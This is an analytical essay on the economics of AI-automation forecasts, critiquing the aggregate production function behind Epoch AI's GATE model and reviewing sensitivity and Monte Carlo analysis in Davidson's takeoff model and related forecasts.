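A production function represents all capital with a single number, K. Lorries, warehouses and lathes have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up their values in money. Joan Robinson attacked this practice in 1953. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) recounts the dispute that followed, the Cambridge capital controversy. It got its name because Robinson's side was based in Cambridge, England, and the defenders, who included Robert Solow and Paul Samuelson, in Cambridge,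 Massachusetts.

In the simple theory, a lower interest rate makes firms use more capital per worker. Robinson's side found cases, known as re-switching, where this fails. In an example that Samuelson published in 1966, a firm can make the same product in two ways. Method A takes seven hours of labour two years before the sale. Method B takes two hours three years before and six hours one year before. With interest rate i and wages of 1, the costs are:

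- Method A: 7(1 + i)²
- Method B: 2(1 + i)³ + 6(1 + i)

Method A is cheaper when the interest rate is below 50%, method B is cheaper between 50% and 100%, and method A is cheaper again above 100%. Neither method can therefore be called the one that uses more capital, and no single measure of capital can fall steadily as the interest rate rises. Baqaee and Farhi think Robinson's side won the argument but "arguably lost the war" because it had no workable replacement.

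Franklin Fisher asked when the production functions of separate firms add up to one for the whole economy. *The Aggregate Production Function* (Felipe and McCombie, 2025) quotes his 2005 summary. Unless doubling all inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), an aggregate function is unlikely to exist. Even with constant returns, the conditions are so strict that Fisher called its existence "a non-event". Capital, for instance, can be aggregated only if firms' technologies differ at most in how productive their capital is, so that one firm's machine always counts as a fixed number of another's. Fisher also rejected the argument that the function might still be a good approximation, since that would require the conditions to nearly hold.

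These objections are less serious for GATE's digital workers, because computation has a natural unit and the same chips can do many tasks, but they apply fully to ordinary capital. An automated economy might have few offices and many robots, and measuring capital by its total monetary value could hide that change completely.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Defenders of the production function have often replied that it fits the data very well. The economist Anwar Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, showed that it would fit well even if it were wrong. National accounts divide output Q into wages and profits:

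Q = wL + rK

Here w is the average wage, L is labour and r is the rate of profit on capital. If profits are a share s of output, then rK = sQ and wL = (1 − s)Q. Both rK/s and wL/(1 − s) therefore equal Q, which means that

Q = (rK/s)^s × (wL/(1 − s))^(1−s) = B × K^s × L^(1−s)

B collects the terms in w, r and s. If the profit share is constant, the equation has the same form as a production function with fixed exponents, with B in place of technology. But it follows from accounting alone, without any assumption about how the economy produces things.

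Shaikh illustrated this with invented data on output and capital per worker that spelled "HUMBUG" when plotted. He combined them with the US profit shares from Solow's 1957 study and applied Solow's method. The production function fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.993), with an exponent on capital of 0.34, equal to the average profit share. The accounting implied an exponent of 0.35 for Solow's own data, close to Solow's estimate of 0.353.

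Solow answered by fitting a function with steady technical progress to Shaikh's humbug data. It fitted badly and gave capital a negative exponent, whereas real data do much better on this test. Shaikh replied that no economic theory requires progress to be steady. Solow's test does show that US wages and profit rates followed fairly smooth trends, which accounting alone cannot guarantee, but these trends are little evidence of how machines and workers combine in production.

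Fisher had found the same thing by simulation. He ran 1,010 economies designed to break his conditions, and a function with fixed exponents still worked well whenever labour's share of income happened to be stable. He concluded that stable shares explain the good fit, not the other way round.

Felipe and McCombie extend the argument to production functions with an elasticity of substitution other than 1. If they are right, a good fit is also weak evidence about how easily one input can replace another. GATE's exponents could still be right, but their long record of fitting the data mostly reflects stable income shares, and it gives little reason to expect the same shares once AI does most of the work.

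### From small changes to thousandfold ones

The table compares GATE's elasticity of substitution of 1 between work and ordinary capital with an elasticity of 0.6. Both cases start with the same income shares and hold ordinary capital constant.

| Increase in total work | Output with an elasticity of 1 (GATE) | Output with an elasticity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.064 times | 1.063 times |
| 2-fold | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
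| 10-fold | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 1,000-fold | 89 times | 4.7 times |

The two economies' outputs are almost indistinguishable after a 10% change in AI, but they differ by a factor of 19 after a 1,000-fold change. If ordinary capital also grew 1,000-fold, output would grow 1,000-fold in both economies. The elasticity therefore matters most when AI grows much faster than the other inputs.

The exponents may change as well. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that a smooth production function can emerge from plants in which no substitution is possible. In a simplified version with one input, each plant needs a fixed amount of labour per unit of output, and firms use the most efficient plants first. If each doubling of the highest labour requirement that firms will accept quadruples the total capacity in use, output also quadruples, and employment rises eightfold because the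 average labour requirement doubles. Since 8^(2/3) = 4, output is proportional to employment to the power 2/3.

That exponent describes how efficiency varies among existing plants, not how any one plant works, so it might no longer apply if automated factories replaced them.

Baqaee and Farhi generalise this idea by treating the aggregate production function as a result of how easily each industry can substitute its inputs and which industries buy from which. In a second paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), they measure the errors from ignoring this structure. The usual approximation, Hulten's theorem, weights each industry's productivity change by its sales. Allowing for changes in those weights almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. It also accounts for a 20-percentage-point reduction in US productivity growth between 1948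 and 2014, as industries with slow productivity growth took a rising share of sales. The economic changes behind these errors were far smaller than those in GATE.

### What "30% growth" would measure

GATE has only one good, so its output is a simple quantity. A real economy has millions of goods, and statisticians calculate growth in real GDP as a weighted average:

g = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + …

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and b₁ is its current share of spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to GDP. When a good becomes very abundant, its price often falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of spending shrinks and further increases add less to GDP.

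Using old prices would avoid this but produce absurd results. Jess Riedel, commenting on a post by the economist Philip Trammell, points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. At that price, the nearly 10^21 transistors that factories now make each year would be worth about $10^24, or roughly ten billion times the world's actual output.

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that measured growth could be slow even after full automation. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives a numerical example:

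1. At first there is one good, and its quantity grows 2% a year. GDP therefore also grows 2% a year.
2. Full automation arrives, along with a second good. For 14 years, productivity rises 30% a year in both goods. People want no more of the first good at current prices, so they take all the gains in the second. GDP grows 30% a year, and the first good shrinks to 1/67 of spending.
3. After that, the quantity of the first good doubles every year, but output of the second stops growing. Each doubling halves the first good's price, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is 100%/67, or 1.5% a year.

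Without the second good, GDP would have grown 100% a year in the last stage, yet people would have been much worse off.

Riedel objected that Trammell's example is essentially the Baumol effect. Two old goods would give the same result, because the result depends on what people want, not on novelty or automation. This is mathematically right, but the usual remedy for the Baumol effect is to automate the remaining tasks, and in Trammell's example AI has already automated everything people used to make. Riedel also expects growth to stay fast as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

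The example matters in practice only if output of new goods tends to grow more slowly than output of old ones. In a later essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) suggests two reasons why it might. Researchers must divide their effort among more goods, and producers need experience with a new good before they can expand its output quickly. Neither reason always applies, since output of computer chips has grown much faster than that of many older goods.

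Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already have, while spending keeps moving to newer and scarcer goods. In this economy, measured growth never speeds up. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) likewise explains how GDP can grow steadily without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

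The most serious problem for a production function is that GDP can depend on an economy's history. Trammell imagines an economy where food production grows 5% a year. The string quartet is then invented, and the number of performances grows only 1% a year. As people spend a larger share of their income on music, GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, people have exactly as much food as if quartets had never existed, but measured GDP is lower. Two economies with identical inputs, technology and goods can therefore have different real GDP, and no formula based only on inputs and technology can produce both figures.

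This cannot happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every level of income. Baqaee and Farhi need similar assumptions about demand to show that an aggregate production function exists. But the rich spend a much smaller share of their income on food than the poor do. Ignoring this may cause only a small error when incomes double, but it could cause a very large one when they rise 700-fold.

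Growth of 30% a year would therefore mean that the goods people currently spend most on were increasing by about 30% a year on average. It would not mean that people had 700 times as much of everything after 25 years, and lower growth would not show that AI had changed little. John Wentworth has argued that the smoothness of past GDP growth is weak evidence against a sudden jump in technology, because the weights in GDP keep moving towards goods that technology has not yet transformed.

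This also limits what users can learn by comparing runs of a simulation. When GDP is higher in one country than another, or in a later decade than an earlier one, people are usually better off. But Trammell argues that this tells us little about which of two possible futures would be better. GATE's users compare possible futures whenever they change a setting and rerun the model.

Ordinary measurement errors add to these difficulties. Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income, and Productivity*, discusses how hard it is to account for better quality and new products. Free software is an extreme case because it can be very useful even though nobody pays for it. Surveys that ask how much money people would accept to give up a product can capture some of this missing value.

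Felipe and McCombie estimate that about 80% of GDP has no physical measure of output. Statisticians usually measure the output of government services by what they cost, with little or no adjustment for productivity. If AI did the same work as a tax office for a tenth of the cost, measured output could fall.

### New tasks and work that people want from people

GATE's formula uses a fixed list of tasks that is hard to extend. Because every task is essential, adding a new kind of work makes the modeled economy poorer. At GATE's default elasticity, spreading the same workforce over 10% more tasks reduces total work by 21%.

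In one solution, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo let new tasks replace old ones and assume that people start with an advantage in the new tasks. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the remaining human tasks each year, while new human tasks equal to 5% of all tasks replace automated ones. The share of tasks that people do then settles at 25% instead of falling to zero, because a fifth of 25% is the same 5% that new tasks add each year.

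This depends on people being better than AI at the new tasks. That was a safe assumption for earlier machines, which could do only the jobs they were designed for, but it is much less safe for AI that can already do every existing task, because such a system could probably learn most new ones quickly too.

People may still prefer a human for some work, such as therapy, teaching or live music. If these services made up half of all spending and their output could not grow, while everything else grew 30% a year, GDP would grow 15% a year. If their share of spending rose to 90%, GDP would grow 3% a year, even with everything else still growing 30%.

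Trammell lists "the human touch", natural beaches and historical artefacts among the goods in fixed supply that might permanently hold back GDP. He points out that banning human labour and the rental of beaches and artefacts would make measured growth explode again, though nobody would benefit from the ban. He gives about a one-in-three chance that some such limit, or one set by natural resources or governance, keeps growth from exceeding ten times its current rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth. Overall, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate at about half.

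### The case for a simple formula

Solow defended the production function in 1957 on practical grounds: "As long as we insist on practicing macro-economics we shall need aggregate relationships." Any forecast of world output has to combine different goods, and a forecaster who refuses to write down a formula will probably use one implicitly. In his review of GATE for Epoch AI, Golub similarly said that explicit formulas give people "a starting point to argue about".

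A simple formula also needs little data, because it may have only one or two parameters to set, such as labour's share of income and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. For much of the 20th century, labour's share was stable enough to make fixed exponents a useful summary, even if they revealed little about technology.

The central argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on this formula. Suppose robots can make everything, including more robots, and a robot's yearly output is worth one new robot. If the economy invests 30% of its output and nothing wears out, the number of robots grows 30% a year, and so can the output of every good. GDP then also grows 30% a year, however the goods are weighted, because they all grow at the same rate. The different kinds of machine also grow at the same rate, so it doesn't matter how statisticians add them up.

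This argument requires roughly constant returns to scale, no binding shortage of natural resources, and continued demand for more of everything. Trammell calls it powerful and thinks growth could eventually go far beyond 30%, given that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He doubts the demand assumption, because people who become much richer may want different goods instead of more of the same.

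Golub objected to GATE's description of this process as accumulating labour. A running copy of an AI system can be switched on or off as needed, so he thought that software, ideas and specialised capital accumulate rather than labour. Investment can increase all of these, so his objection changes the interpretation of the model more than the growth rate. The modellers expect similar predictions if AI instead becomes a steadily better substitute for people within each task.

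The defence is much weaker for partial automation, when digital workers multiply faster than people, buildings and machines. The shape of the production function then has a large effect on growth, and it is in this period, well before full automation, that GATE predicts very fast growth.

### Models with more structure

One alternative is to model each industry separately. Baqaee and Farhi provide formulas that turn industry-level elasticities and data on who buys from whom into elasticities for the whole economy. They also describe an extension to economies where spending patterns change with income. Such a model could represent chip production rising a thousandfold while health care grew slowly, and could update each industry's weight as the economy changed.

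A model with a more detailed production structure would need far more numbers than GATE, including elasticities for industries that do not yet exist. Its formulas would also describe how the economy responds near its current position, so a modeller would have to recalculate them repeatedly during a large transformation. The added detail would make the assumptions easier to check, but the modeller would still have to extrapolate.

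The industry-based estimates of how fast an automated economy could reproduce its machines hold input proportions fixed, which avoids guessing how easily industries could substitute one input for another. But the estimates include almost no consumer demand, so they cannot show whether GDP would grow equally fast.

The economist Jakub Growiec keeps a single production function but changes its inputs. In his framework, "hardware" does physical work and includes machines and human muscle, while "software" supplies the instructions and includes computer code and human thought. Machines can replace people within each group, but hardware and software are poor substitutes for each other.

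Unlike in GATE, cheap AI would provide only a plumber's knowledge, and people or robots would still have to fit the pipes. If hardware stayed fixed, a huge increase in software would soon stop raising output, much as in the right-hand column of the table above. Growth before full automation would therefore depend much more than in GATE on how quickly factories could build robots.

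## Which parameters dominate and how Monte Carlo runs treat uncertainty

Epoch AI's documentation for GATE lists 35 inputs, many with both a default and a range of plausible values. Testing every combination of a low, middle and high value for each input would take about 5×10^16 runs. Modellers therefore need methods that use fewer runs to find out which inputs matter and how uncertain the results are.

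### Four ways to vary the inputs

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their defaults. This is quick but describes only what happens near the defaults. Scenario presets change many inputs together, for example by setting them all to values that favour fast automation. A preset shows the result of a consistent set of assumptions, but not how likely that result is or which assumption is responsible for it.

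In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer draws each input at random from an assumed distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. Variance-based methods then estimate how much of the spread in those results comes from each input.

A small example shows what each method can detect. The time to full automation is roughly the gap between the training requirement and the largest training run so far, divided by the yearly growth in effective training compute, with both measured in orders of magnitude. With GATE's defaults, the gap at the start of 2025 is 10.8 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, so full automation would take about 10.8 years, ignoring extra inference and any change in the growth rate. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, so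 that GATE's range for the requirement covers about two standard deviations either way, and the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

| Distance (orders of magnitude) | Speed (per year) | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| 12.8 | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 10.8 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| 12.8 | 0.8 | 16.0 |

The longer distance alone adds 2 years, and the lower speed alone adds 2.7. Together they add 5.2 years, half a year more than the sum, because a lower speed adds more time over a longer distance. Changing one input at a time would miss this extra half-year, which statisticians call an interaction.

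Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If distance and speed are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, and each is roughly the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean:

(2/10.8)² + (0.2/1)² = 0.034 + 0.040 = 0.074

The distance contributes about 46% of the variance and the speed about 54%. Around two thirds of outcomes fall between 8.2 and 14.2 years. Learning the exact speed would remove more than half the variance but narrow that range by only about a third, because the range's width depends on the square root of the variance.

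Correlation between the inputs can matter as much as either input. If long distances tend to go with high speeds, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves and the range shrinks to 8.9–13.1 years, whereas a correlation of −0.5 raises the variance by half and widens the range to 7.7–15.1 years. When inputs are correlated, there is also no unique way to divide the variance between them.

The usual variance-based measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an independent input X, they are:

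- **First-order index:** Var(E[Y|X])/Var(Y), the share of the variance that would disappear on average if one learned the true value of X.
- **Total index:** E[Var(Y|all other inputs)]/Var(Y), the share that would remain on average if one learned everything except X.

Unlike the first-order index, the total index includes interactions between parameters. When the output in the example is measured in years instead of logarithms, interactions account for only about 2% of the variance. They can account for much more in models with feedback loops.

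### Which inputs matter in the FTM

Davidson knew of no simple formula for how fast the transition would be in his model, as he explains in the *Takeoff speeds report*, so he relied on simulations. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gave each input a best guess, a "conservative" value that slows the transition from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks and an "aggressive" value that speeds it up. He then moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. He concluded that these inputs matter most for the speed of the transition, in this order:

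1. The training requirement.
2. The FLOP gap.
3. How much efficiency research loses when more of it happens at once.
4. The return to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the tasks AI cannot do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can make up for less training.

Five of the seven parameters concern AI research or AI's abilities, and the other two are the thresholds for automation. The seven don't include how strongly human tasks hold back the production of ordinary goods, which economists argue about more than almost anything else, because Davidson measures the transition by what AI can do rather than by GDP.

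The sixth input matters because it determines how much partial automation speeds up research. If AI does half of all research tasks and the number of AI workers is unlimited, research output rises eightfold with a substitution parameter of −0.5, Davidson's best guess in his simplified model. With a parameter of −2, it rises less than threefold.

An input can affect the date of full automation differently from the speed of the transition. Lowering the training requirement speeds up the transition and brings full automation forward. Narrowing the FLOP gap also speeds up the transition but delays full automation, so "aggressive" values do not always give the earliest dates. Davidson assumed that, before spending accelerates, software for training AI doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years. A more optimistic assumption would speed up the transition and bring full automation forward by two to five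 years. Letting AI think for longer in place of some training brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, called the sensitivity analysis behind this ranking "superficial". One limitation is that a parameter tends to rank higher when its range of plausible values is wider. The training requirement ranks first partly because its effect is strong and partly because its value is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

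The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected that an input's effect may be unusual when the other inputs are at their default values. The reviewer asked for the effect of each input, and of pairs of inputs, averaged over all plausible values of the others. The reviewer also suggested calculating how strongly each input is correlated with the results across all the Monte Carlo runs. That would measure something different, since an input with no effect of its own can still be correlated with the results if it tends to rise and fall with an important one.

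Davidson's toy calculation illustrates the reviewer's point. Developers can cross part of the FLOP gap quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. If this covers one order of magnitude and each remaining one takes 2.5 years, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 7.5 years and a gap of two takes 2.5, so halving the gap cuts the time by two thirds. If developers already use as many of the world's chips as they can, the gaps take ten and five years, so halving the gap only halves the time. A low training requirement leaves more room to increase the share of chips used, because AI approaches full automation while the largest runs still use few of the world's chips.

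### The FTM's Monte Carlo runs

For the Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the FTM 10,000 times. For every input except the training requirement, half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. They drew the training requirement from Cotra's distribution with Davidson's adjustments.

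The draws are not independent. Davidson assumed three main correlations:

- **Strong, between growth rates of investment.** If spending on software research rises quickly, spending on hardware research probably does too.
- **Medium, between the training requirement and the FLOP gap.** If full automation needs some very expensive kind of training, AI can probably do the easiest 20% of tasks with much less.
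- **Medium, between a low training requirement and fast growth in investment.** If AI needs less compute, spending starts from a lower base and can rise faster.

The last of these links long distances to low speeds, which widens the spread of dates, as in the example above. The positive correlation between the requirement and the gap narrows the spread of dates, because a high requirement delays full automation while a wide gap brings it forward. But it widens the spread of transition lengths, because a high requirement and a wide gap both lengthen the transition.

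Some combinations of inputs contradict what people already knew about AI. With a training requirement of 10^30 FLOP and a gap of 8 orders of magnitude, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^22 FLOP, yet developers had already used 3×10^24. The program keeps the training requirement but redraws the other inputs whenever the combination implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Davidson kept the training requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for AI's limited abilities, and he did not want to count the same evidence twice.

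This rule removes many of the wide gaps and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. That accounts for about one year of the difference between the best-guess transition of five years and the Monte Carlo median of three. The other year comes from runs in which AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development when the transition begins.

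The table compares the results with Davidson's own probabilities.

| Percentile | Date of full cognitive automation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (simulated) | The same (Davidson's own view) | Years from 5% to 20% growth in GWP (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 2032 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
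| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 20 | 12.2 |

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median date for AI that can do all cognitive work (2045) and a slightly longer median transition (3.6 years). The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the inputs, and the difference between them is tiny compared with the spread.

The simulated growth rates rise steeply just before full automation. Ten years before it, the median doubling time of GWP is 21 years, or growth of about 3% a year. Growth is about 9% five years before full automation and about 33% two years before. Davidson considers these rates too high because the FTM has no delay between developing AI and using it.

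### What the 2100 cutoff does

The simulated transition lengths cover only the runs in which AI can do all cognitive tasks before 2100. This happens in 89% of runs, according to *Monte Carlo analysis*, Epoch AI's page of results. The published percentiles leave out the other 11% because those runs have no complete transition to measure.

Assuming that every excluded run would have had a very long transition gives an upper limit on the effect of excluding them. The median of all runs would then be the 56th percentile of the published ones (0.50/0.89), or roughly 3.5 years instead of 2.9, and the 80th percentile would rise from 7.6 years to about 12.5. The condition therefore has little effect on the typical transition but could exclude a large share of the slowest ones. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the excluded runs combine a very high training requirement with a narrow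 gap, which makes the transition late but fast.

The dates in the table include all runs. Counting only those that finish before 2100 would move the median from 2043 to about 2041.

Subtracting one median date from another is also a misleading way to estimate the length of the transition. The median date for automating 20% of cognitive tasks is 2038 and the median for automating all of them is 2043, but the median transition takes only three years. The figures differ because the runs in the middle of one distribution aren't the same as those in the middle of the other, and because the length of the transition is measured only in runs that finish before 2100.

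In the most informative test, Davidson replaced one of the distributions and reran the whole analysis with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date moved from 2043 to 2033, the 90th percentile moved from 2100 or later to 2054, and the median transition fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. With 10,000 runs, sampling error in the median date is less than half a year, so changing this one distribution shifted the median date about 20 times as much as sampling error would.

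### GATE's ranking and its cautious run

GATE does not include a Monte Carlo analysis. Epoch AI says that, in its experience, the most important inputs are the training requirement, the FLOP gap and the returns to hardware and software research. According to GATE's documentation, Epoch plans to release a fuller sensitivity analysis. Epoch's ranking largely agrees with Davidson's, but this is weak confirmation because much of GATE's structure and several of its numbers come from the FTM.

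GATE's documentation gives ranges for most inputs but generally no distributions within them, and it gives no guidance on which inputs should be correlated, so a user would have to decide these things before running a Monte Carlo analysis. The default for λ, which sets how strongly research spending affects progress, is 0.14, but the stated range is 0.25 to 1. Multiplying each end of the range by the price adjustment listed beside it, as Epoch AI did for the default, gives a range of about 0.06 to 1. Doubling the research budget would then speed up progress by between 4% and 100%.

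The option called "beliefs" represents investors' doubt rather than the modeller's, so it doesn't replace such an analysis. In Epoch AI's example, investors start out believing there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it can do everything. This doubt makes them invest less, which slows automation. But in the simulated world AI always reaches the highest level that investors consider possible, here 100%.

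A modeller with the same doubts would run GATE three times, with automation ending at 50%, 80% and 100% of tasks, and weight the results by 50%, 30% and 20%. The option allows each of these runs if investors are certain of the right limit. In the run with half the weight, growth from automation would end when AI could do half of all tasks.

GATE also makes its investors slightly too optimistic about full automation when it updates their beliefs. They initially put a 50% probability on AI never automating more than 50% of tasks. Once AI passes that limit, GATE splits this probability evenly between the two remaining possibilities, which gives 55% for a limit of 80% and 45% for full automation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would keep the original ratio of 3 to 2 and give 60% and 40%.

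Potlogea and Ho came closest to stress-testing GATE when they ran it with three cautious options switched on together: undervalued research, doubtful investors and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive near full automation.

This is a scenario preset, so it cannot show which option slowed growth most. It also keeps the default values for the four inputs that Epoch AI considers most important. If workers cannot move, ordinary capital is fixed and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the ceiling on output rises by about 33% in the year after AI has automated 40% of tasks. Raising the training requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^41 FLOP lowers the increase to about 22%, because each tenfold rise in compute then automates fewer tasks.

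Potlogea and Ho left these options off by default because adding more and more obstacles might amount to tuning GATE to produce a preferred result. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to leaving obstacles out. They also argue that their simulations produce large accelerations more often than not. That frequency depends on which settings the modellers chose to try, so it is weak evidence of how probable an acceleration is.

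### Sensitivity in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which bases its training requirement on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, has a different dominant input. One especially important input is whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the last. The modellers published a basic sensitivity analysis, and the five main sliders on their website control the inputs with the largest effects on both dates and takeoff speed.

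The table shows why, assuming the next doubling takes five months. Fifteen doublings turn one working day into about 130 working years, roughly the modellers' estimate of what it would take to replace an AI company's programmers.

| Doublings needed | Each takes 10% less time than the last | All take the same time | Each takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
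| 15 | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 13.2 years |

A modeller who expected to need only five doublings, and varied one input at a time, would conclude that the change in difficulty hardly matters. With 15 doublings, the same change makes a fourfold difference. If the four corner cases of the table are equally likely, the number of doublings accounts for 43% of the variance, the change in difficulty for 33% and their interaction for 24%. Averaging over the other inputs, as the reviewer of Davidson's report recommended, would show that the change in difficulty matters.

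The modellers gave less attention to assumptions they expected to matter little, such as whether AI companies divide their compute in the best way between experiments and training. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it means that untested expectations about sensitivity shaped the model. The modellers would also have liked to estimate the training requirement by several methods, which would have tested more than changing the numbers within one method.

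### What random draws leave out

A Monte Carlo analysis gives no probability to values outside its ranges. Davidson's draws never go beyond his conservative and aggressive values, which makes extreme results too rare. He also thinks he overestimated the correlations, which would make extreme results too common, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out. GATE does not allow a substitution parameter of zero or more, which rules out tasks being good substitutes for one another, although some estimates based on occupations suggest that they are. This restriction makes GATE's growth estimates more conservative.

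Computing errors can also exclude values. GATE searches for the best investment plan in every run, and Epoch AI warns that this search becomes unreliable for some input values. If a Monte Carlo analysis discarded failed runs, and runs failed most often when growth was very fast, the remaining runs would understate the chance of very fast growth.

Errors in the equations are the hardest to deal with, because every run uses the same equations. In *GATE review*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt objected that GATE effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people, which might, for instance, find much quicker ways to build chip factories. Changing the values of GATE's existing inputs can't fully represent this. The reviewer of Davidson's report compared forecasts of this kind to predicting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, and expected reality to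 differ substantially from the FTM for reasons that are hard to name in advance.

Davidson tried to allow for some of these errors by hand. He gave about a 6% chance to a sudden jump in AI progress around human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly for this reason, he raised the probability of a transition shorter than a year by about ten percentage points. He also lengthened transitions in general by about 30% to account for delays in using AI, moving workers and gathering data. These corrections are rough, but better than treating the simulated distribution as complete. If there is a 30% chance that a model's equations are badly wrong, its 90% range reliably covers only 63% of the total probability.

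Comparing models is a weaker test when they are not independent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that the FTM and GATE both took their method for estimating the training requirement from Cotra's biological anchors. If that method is wrong, both models are wrong in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### The dispute over climate models

Economists had a similar argument about climate policy. Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term best known for models that combine the climate with the economy. Governments use those climate models to estimate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called them "close to useless" for analysing policy.

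He complained that modellers can choose very influential inputs almost freely. At a discount rate of 3%, for example, $100 of climate damage a century from now counts as $5.20 today, but at 5% it counts as only 76 cents. He also argued that the damage function, which converts warming into lost output, had no real basis in theory or data, especially for large temperature rises. He thought Monte Carlo runs could not solve the problem because nobody knew the right distributions to draw from.

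The discount rate matters less in GATE than in climate models because most of the simulated change happens within a few decades. At 3% and 7%, the ends of GATE's range, $100 in ten years is worth $74 and $51 today. GATE's automation function is more closely comparable to the damage function in climate models. Both convert a physical quantity into an economic effect and extend far beyond the available data. Pindyck's criticism arguably applies more strongly to GATE, since climate models at least have well-tested physics behind the link from emissions to temperature.

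Defenders of climate models, including John Weyant, replied that the models help people work out what explicit assumptions imply and compare policies, even when the absolute numbers are unreliable. Governments have to put some value on emissions when they write regulations. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of catastrophic outcomes, but experts also have to reason from some model, and theirs may be harder to inspect.

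This defence works when GATE is used to explore assumptions, as Epoch AI recommends. It works less well for the FTM's percentiles, which look like probabilities of real events. AI forecasts have one advantage over climate forecasts, because many can be checked within a few years. The reviewer of Davidson's report suggested starting the FTM in 2012 to see how well it reproduced the following decade, and listing surprising predictions that could be checked by about 2027.

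## How the forecasts compare with the data so far

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with the usual 3% or so. No data up to late 2026 suggest such a jump. How much this counts against GATE depends on which part of the model is being tested.

Economists can check a model of something that hasn't happened yet by starting it in the past and seeing whether it reproduces what followed. They can also compare its first simulated years with new data, or compare its predictions with interest rates and share prices, which depend on what investors expect.

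GATE couldn't reproduce the steady growth of the 20th century because it holds general technology constant. If AI automated nothing new, income per person in the model would eventually stop growing. GATE's growth figures therefore haven't been tested against historical data. Epoch AI plans to model productivity growth more realistically in future versions.

### GATE's first years

Growth of 23% would add about $24 trillion to world output in one year, roughly 70% of what the United States produces. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, but the July 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 US indicators, found US output growing at around its historical average.

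A planner model like GATE starts with the world's actual chips, machines and workers, but does not base investment on people's actual behaviour. The planner can choose any level of investment in the first simulated year, while real companies are limited by budgets, contracts and doubts. GATE's path therefore diverges from the data in that first year, when the planner puts about a quarter of world output into AI.

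GATE's 23% growth forecast depended on spending that never took place. Its failure is strong evidence that the model's planner doesn't behave like real investors, but it is little evidence of how much growth that spending would have produced. The failure also discredits GATE's dates, which all depend on the early surge in investment. The relationship between automation and growth is less affected, because it depends mainly on how tasks combine and how quickly AI becomes able to do new ones.

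### What data centres have added to US output

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated what the US economy would look like without the data-centre boom, using FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996. By the third quarter of 2026, yearly spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards GDP. He also allowed for higher interest rates, which hold back other investment. After these adjustments, he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%.

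The stock market boom that came with the construction makes shareholders richer, so they spend more. Including this extra spending doubles the effect on the level of GDP to about 0.6%. That is the total effect since mid-2024, so it amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

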